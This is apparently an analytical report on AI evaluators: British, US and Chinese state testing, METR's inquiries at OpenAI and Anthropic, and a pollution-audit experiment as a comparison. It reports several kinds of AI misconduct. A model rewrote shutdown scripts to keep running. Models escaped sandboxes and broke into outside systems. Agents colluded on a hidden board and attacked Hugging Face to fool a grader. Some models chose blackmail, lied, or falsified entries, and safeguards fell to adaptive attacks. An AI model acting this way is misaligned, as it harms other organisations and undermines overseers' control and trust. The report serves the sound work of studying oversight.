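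On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the simulated company network without help in every completed run, although the network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error, which AISI disclosed, gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do, rather than what a criminal with an ordinary account could do.

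AISI published these findings about American models almost six months after the reported halt in Washington. The British government evidently thought the findings were safe to publish. If it was right, security alone does not justify withholding every result of this kind.

State testers can also cause the kind of harm they are looking for. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. UK government testers reported a separate case. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards and asks it to attack a network has to be certain the network is isolated, and a public body can fail to isolate it as easily as a company can.

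### How much is the state, and how much is this government?

AISI's record suggests that the American centre's small budget, rapid loss of directors and halt in publication were choices by one government, and that public evaluators do not have to work this way. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes unwelcome findings. Closeness to political leaders may therefore be safe as long as they do not control what the evaluator can publish.

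Both governments also chose to leave the two bodies without legal power. The French drug agency could take a medicine off the market, so lawmakers can give a public evaluator such authority. Congress has considered bills that would write the American centre's duties into law, double its regular funding to $20 million or give it a role in licensing private auditors.

Being part of the state does seem to bring the risk of such decisions. A president can remove a public evaluator's director, stop its reports or move its staff without asking anyone outside the government. British ministers have not done this to AISI, but it has only been tested for a few years, under sympathetic governments. A president cannot simply order an independent group to be quiet, though the group can still lose its funding or its access.

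Britain may also find openness easier because the companies it embarrasses are mostly American. The US centre's reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fit the same pattern, since all were about another country's models. This is a guess based on only two countries. A better test would be whether a government publishes damaging findings about its own leading developers.

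## China's state assessment of AI models

The American and British testing bodies rely on developers to share their models voluntarily. In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must file it with the government and submit a safety assessment. The Chinese state therefore comes closer than any other to being the only outside examiner of frontier AI, although Chinese research groups and foreign testers also publish evaluations of Chinese models.

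### Filing a service

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the rules behind the state assessment in July 2023. Article 17 of those rules requires a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a technical document called TC260-003 set the criteria for that assessment. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the document.

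Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company may assess its own service or hire a third party to do so. The assessor decides whether the service conforms to each provision and attaches evidence. If the company does its own assessment, its legal representative and the heads of its safety and legal reviews must sign the report. A company that fails some provisions must explain why it failed and how it will meet them. Anyone who builds a service on another company's model must use one that has completed filing.

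A national standard based on this document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with a police research institute and several universities. The companies brought expertise, but they were also helping to write a test they would have to pass.

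In practice, the company can collect the evidence, and the state judges it. Neither document requires officials to repeat the tests or anyone to publish the report. Both cover services the public uses through a chat window or a programming interface. On a plain reading, they do not cover a model a company uses only internally, or one that people download and run themselves.

### Thirty-one risks

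The standard lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each kind:

| Group | Kinds of risk | Examples | Questions for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
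| Violating other people's rights | 7 | defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failing in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the whole bank must hold at least 2,000. The assessor draws at least 1,000 for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark. In each set, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

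Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The first covers political content and discrimination, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions from it. The second holds questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample from this bank, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every question about politics.

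The rules also cover training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96 percent of 4,000 randomly chosen items must be free of such content. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. A model built to pass these tests will probably do badly on the American centre's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives, as DeepSeek's models did in 2025.

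The main test has two weaknesses even for the content it covers. First, the company can write its own questions, and the 2025 standard suggests using a question bank to improve the model and then testing it again. Nothing requires the company to reserve unseen questions for the test. Second, the pass mark is an average. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern one kind of risk, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

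### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction. None of the 31 risks names these dangers. An assessor could include a question about making a bomb under "endangering national security" or harm to health, but does not have to.

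Adding more questions would solve only part of the problem. A question bank shows whether a model produces forbidden text, but not whether it can use tools to carry out the many steps of a cyberattack. An average pass mark also makes little sense for weapons, because 900 harmless answers don't make up for one workable recipe. The 2025 standard requires companies to look for backdoors and malicious inputs, but those checks protect the model from attackers and don't address the harm it could do to other people.

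Chinese officials have written for years about the danger of losing control of AI. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a series of official safety frameworks that address it. In the first, from September 2024, officials wrote that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, replicating itself and seeking power. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

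TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that models have begun to speed up their own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control. The framework also has separate appendices on managing the risks of agents and grading risks by severity.

Work on tests has been less ambitious, at least in public. In July 2026, Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started to build a safety benchmark. It was meant to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

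So the filing test centred on public opinion, and the published rules added other dangers mostly as principles. This would leave a blind spot if regulators looked at nothing else. They may run further private tests, as the American centre does, but the published standards don't show whether they do.

### Chinese evaluators outside the state

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Nine of the 31 had results by the day of release. The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, and any company that filed a service should have given the state an assessment. The count also covers earlier years, when models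 could do much less harm.

Outside groups fill some of this gap. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a public platform that tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, which are largely the subjects missing from the state's list. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have published similar tests, including some for self-replication and for collusion between models.

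DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to study one of its models, and Concordia AI published the results in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. According to the report, the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The evaluators had only black-box access.

They found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to get past its safeguards. To keep running, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant tests without added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was in a test.

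This shows that a Chinese group can examine a leading Chinese developer's model for catastrophic risks and publish criticism of it. In CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University, a professor and the head of a start-up also publicly discussed the risks of open models, the value of third-party evaluation and a "worrying turn" towards closed benchmarks. AsiaOne reports that Chinese standards envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models.

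The limits of this freedom are less clear. DeepSeek invited its evaluators, and the five subjects they covered did not include the political content that the state tests most closely. None of these examples shows whether a Chinese group could publish a report that faulted the regulators.

### Testing Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Later that month it released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, so anyone with enough computing power could examine K3 without Moonshot's permission.

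The joint British and American assessment in July covered K3's cyber abilities. One benchmark tested models on writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among downloadable models. But K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

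In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The testers called these results preliminary, since they could run only some of their tests on K3, and the simulated network had no defenders.

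In August the US company Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a testing environment made by the British institute. According to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), the model used a flaw in the environment's configuration to reach the internet and did no direct harm. Frontier Security's chief executive called K3 "a very good hacking model" in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). This description overstates the evidence, because the government testers had found K3 well behind the best American models and the escape was also a result of the flaw in the test environment. American models had escaped from tests in the same weeks and, unlike K3, then broke into other organisations' systems.

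The government testers had measured what K3 could do in a cyberattack. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined how the model tended to behave in two set-ups. One was Moonshot's own service, which filters requests and lets the model reason before it answers. The other was a copy of the weights on another company's computers, with no filter and reasoning switched off.

| Test | Moonshot's service | Copy of the weights |
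|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty score when it had a reason to lie (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users towards undermining human control | 7% | 95% |

A report on either set-up alone would have been badly misleading. But the filter and the reasoning changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. K3 was not the worst model on every test. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and none for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

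K3 usually recognised the tests. Agarwal read 100 transcripts by hand, and in every one the model wrote that it was in an evaluation. In 53 of them, it named Anthropic, whose researchers had designed the scenarios. The results are therefore weak evidence of how K3 would behave in a situation it took to be real.

OpenAI, whose models the audit used for comparison, revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use after a benchmark of questions about dangerous biology had passed through its system. Agarwal found no sign that this had affected the results, but an evaluator without a formal agreement can lose access by running a standard test. Moonshot had not replied to the audit when it came out on 10 August.

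Four months after K3's release, Concordia AI, a private Chinese group, published an assessment covering the same kinds of risk. It was a study of DeepSeek that included K3 as one of the comparison models. No Chinese public body appears to have published its own findings on K3's cyber abilities or its tendency to escape control. Outsiders can't tell from the lack of published findings whether regulators tested K3 and were satisfied, privately told Moonshot to change it, or never looked at these risks.

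In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It is unknown whether regulators asked for this or the foreign reports prompted it. Moonshot planned to publish the new weights too, which would let outsiders check the claim but also try to train the ability back in.

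## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Concordia AI examined DeepSeek's model by invitation and for a fee. METR, probably the best-known outside evaluator in the United States, also needs an invitation, but it takes no payment from the companies it examines. In 2026 its staff worked inside OpenAI and then inside Anthropic, and both times they learned things nobody could have learned by testing the public models. Both companies had the right to redact, and Anthropic used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

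### Who the evaluators are and how they get in

METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Redwood Research, which looks for ways to control a model even if it is working against its developer, provided one of the three people for METR's inquiry at OpenAI. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or hide what they are trying to do.

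METR relies mainly on donations. It lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. Britain's AI Security Institute also gives it money, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical help, so METR is not entirely separate from the state. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it used about $400,000 of free credits at OpenAI in six days.

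With this many donors, METR is much less likely than the Office of Technology Assessment to close because one funder loses interest. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so METR cannot replace one that denies it access.

In most places, no law requires developers to admit outside evaluators. Public bodies normally hold inspection rights, so METR, a private group with no official role, gets access only when a company agrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

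Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they examine and do not depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, but under a pledge like this one the company still chooses the evaluators and sets the terms of their access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked in September how to ensure that the promised access would produce useful results. METR's work at OpenAI that summer shows how much the usefulness of an evaluation depends on those terms.

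### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what the agents did. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared space and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw, and many had tasks that could not be completed that way. They looked for a way to fool the software that graded them, and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how it worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. In about 7 percent of the records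 METR studied, agents had falsified some entries, though only in small experiments. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They wrote a report in which they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they complained that the data were incomplete, so they returned for two more days in the middle of the month.

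The repeat visits greatly changed the inquiry. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did and reasoned. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, and a sample chosen that way will make almost every agent look like an attacker. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the shared message board, whether or not they attacked anyone. METR then picked 100 messages at random, traced them back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The team learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not, as it had assumed, a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the team had left after two days, it would have misunderstood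 who was organising the work.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, since it could have let the first version stand. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data from the company's staff. It talked to nine researchers in some depth but could not question the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. METR also had to take OpenAI's word on some points, including that the transcripts were unredacted.

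OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that day, and the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. But OpenAI has said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. METR therefore could not investigate how the behaviour began or how far it eventually went.

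METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. They included which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. METR answered that it had, because the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, which pushes agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer is fair, but it also suits OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on the test.

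The agreement did not cover three other subjects from METR's earlier post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problems. A regulator deciding whether the company could safely continue would probably have started with these subjects.

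On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the internal system they were misusing. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused some tests, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were again sending each other messages through the same kind of system, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Readers can use the dates in METR's report to ask whether OpenAI restarted too soon, but METR could not try to answer because the question was outside the terms it had accepted.

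### What METR could publish about OpenAI

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. Those details would help other developers avoid building a similar model, though they could also help a competitor copy it.

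To protect itself, METR opens each report with a statement of whether the company removed anything important. For the OpenAI inquiry, METR said the company had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the text.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admitted that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims.

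Few overseers admit the pressure they are under as frankly as METR does here, which is a reason to trust its honesty. The admission also confirms that an evaluator can soften a report without any threat from the company, because it wants to be invited back. Readers cannot tell which passages were softened. Like METR, the French inspectors who investigated Mediator lacked the power to search the company's files, but the government had ordered their inquiry, so they did not need to stay on good terms with Servier.

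### AI agents that read the evidence

The roughly 1,300 transcripts contained too much text for anyone to read in full. If each had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for the whole set. Many were several times longer. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

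These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their analyses also tended to take the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

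METR found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The broad findings are fairly reliable because they rest on counts of messages and agents that several kinds of data support. The accounts of what individual agents were thinking are less reliable, especially where an AI analyst chose the extract and no person read the whole transcript.

Greater legal powers would not have solved this problem. A public body with the right to seize every record at OpenAI would also have had to use AI to read them, though it could have insisted on more time and perhaps used another company's model.

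### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR had far more time at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with less than four at OpenAI, where three people were on site for six days. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It did not pay METR but again let it use its models for free.

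The team wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. If better models help a company build the next ones sooner, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone knows how to test for them.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the rate at which the score had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

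| How METR made the estimate | New rate, if the old rate is 1 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

As a hypothetical example, if the score used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19. The estimate applies only to tasks with a clear goal, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this very uncertain.

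The range matters as much as the headline figure, because 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The figure of 1.4 for the whole industry could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The published scores alone make a doubling plausible but don't prove it.

METR could not have produced this estimate from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument much harder. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which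 is some reassurance that the team did not simply find what it expected.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

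This was a sharp change from METR's earlier work:

| METR's report | Company | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI | Details of a checklist, long extracts of reasoning and some context; no effect on conclusions |
| Review of risks from companies' internal agents, early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Nothing important beyond what the report points out |
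| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI | Most verbatim reasoning and some training details; nothing else important |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The details for GPT-5 come from Sato, a METR staff member, and those for early 2026 come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Much of the difference is probably due to subject matter, since an account of why a company's research is speeding up consists largely of trade secrets, and a description of how agents misbehaved contains few.

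Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has merit, because if AI progress is getting dangerously fast, publishing information that speeds it up would add to the danger. But the same explanation would cover anything a company wants to keep from its competitors, and readers can't tell whether information was removed for safety or for commercial advantage.

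The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read it differently. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, which may be right, but nobody outside can check. In 1988, readers of the Office of Technology Assessment's missile-defence report could likewise see its conclusions but not the three chapters behind them.

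Six weeks before the Anthropic report came out, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the argument over standards. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because a bare verdict looks the same whether or not the work behind it was good. Cotra accepted that companies' secrets make complete openness impossible. She thought the Hugging Face report had come fairly close, although it left out the prompts and code that METR had used. The Anthropic report is much further from complete openness.

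METR could have refused to publish on these terms, but then the public would not have learned of the acceleration. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the report to be published. He also backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would use the state's power to obtain evidence that an outsider has seen but cannot disclose.

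### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already described the acceleration publicly in its August 2026 risk report. It wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report.

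The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

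The public statement was therefore true to Anthropic's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the line. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

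Only someone with the private version could have spotted the difference in wording. Anthropic shared that version voluntarily, so it was more open with METR than with everyone else. Anthropic also has an internal check that it might have used sooner. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the August edition.

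### Are the evaluators too close to the developers?

Critics of this arrangement can point out that the people who worry about losing control of AI are a small group who move between developers, evaluators and government. Greenblatt worked on the OpenAI inquiry as a Redwood researcher under contract to METR, and METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. An evaluator may find it hard to accuse former colleagues of recklessness.

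METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in the relevant report. It also refuses company money. These measures deal fairly well with payments and shareholdings, but less well with friendships, which are hard to declare formally.

METR's record is a better defence than its rules. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size and to how the company had framed the questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff more access, which suggests that at least one developer will tolerate sharp criticism.

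The acceleration estimate is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic may not have minded it. Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about the pace of AI progress since September. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding that it is improving its models unusually fast may appeal to investors.

Public bodies have this problem too, since the US government's testing centre has also recruited people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who knows enough to examine a frontier model has probably worked with people who build such models, so banning all such ties would leave very few examiners.

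Shared concerns may be a bigger risk than personal loyalty. METR exists to study loss of control over AI, which also worries many safety researchers at the companies. It is well placed to notice agents that conspire to cheat on a test, but has little reason to look for other harms, such as chatbots that hurt vulnerable users. If METR were the only evaluator, those harms could go unnoticed. Anthropic fills one gap by using SecureBio, but the company still decides which gaps to fill.

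### Do companies act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard, is an attempt to measure how often companies respond to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation groups had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models and narrowed them down:

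| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that might be a real safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met the study's test for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

The public record shows no adequate response in 86 percent of the significant cases. A response counted as adequate only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and publicly said that the finding was the reason.

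This test is strict, so the figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A developer might fix a problem quietly or without crediting the outsider who found it, or it might have found the problem first in its own tests. Anthropic's November statement about its threshold would also fail the test, since it announced no safeguard and did not present METR's review as the reason. But unannounced fixes give the public little assurance, because no outsider can check that they happened or worked. Casper and colleagues recommend formal duties to respond and follow up, like those in the drug, transport and finance industries.

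The study pooled government institutes with private evaluators, so its 86 percent figure does not show which group companies listen to more. The figure does suggest that an evaluator without legal authority gains little from being part of the state, which fits the record of the American testing centre.

Accidents seem to change companies' behavior more than outside evaluators do. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face. That attack showed OpenAI that its agents could break into another company. Evaluators are supposed to bring about such changes before the damage occurs, but they have achieved little of this so far.

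Governments have not made up for the companies' silence. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

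## Pollution audits and rosiglitazone: do payment and access explain the failures?

METR is private and the US testing centre is public, but both depend on AI companies for access. Perhaps who pays an overseer and what it may see matter more than whether it belongs to the state. If so, a private evaluator with secure funding and full access would do about as well as a public one, and a public body without them would fail just as a private one would.

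We can't tell from the earlier cases whether payment and access explain the failures, because the public and private overseers also differed in money, access and much else. A better test would change the payment or the access and keep the same kind of overseer. Economists ran such a test of payment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone is close to a test of access, because outside researchers first judged the drug from summaries and later got the patients' records.

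### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper: an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

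Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Working with the regulator, the team ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. It picked about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

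1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

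The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of factories in both groups, which gave these results:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 85% | 56% |
| The researchers, from a common fund | 67% | 62% |

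Under the old system, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system cut that share by roughly 80 percent.

The readings for particles in smoke show how the auditors cheated. Under the old system they reported only 7 percent of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. The auditors put 73 percent of factories just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Some of those factories were much cleaner than the auditors reported, presumably because writing down a passing number was cheaper than measuring.

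Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of the 34 firms did. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This is the best evidence for the payment explanation, because the difference can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. It shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers capped the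 highest readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

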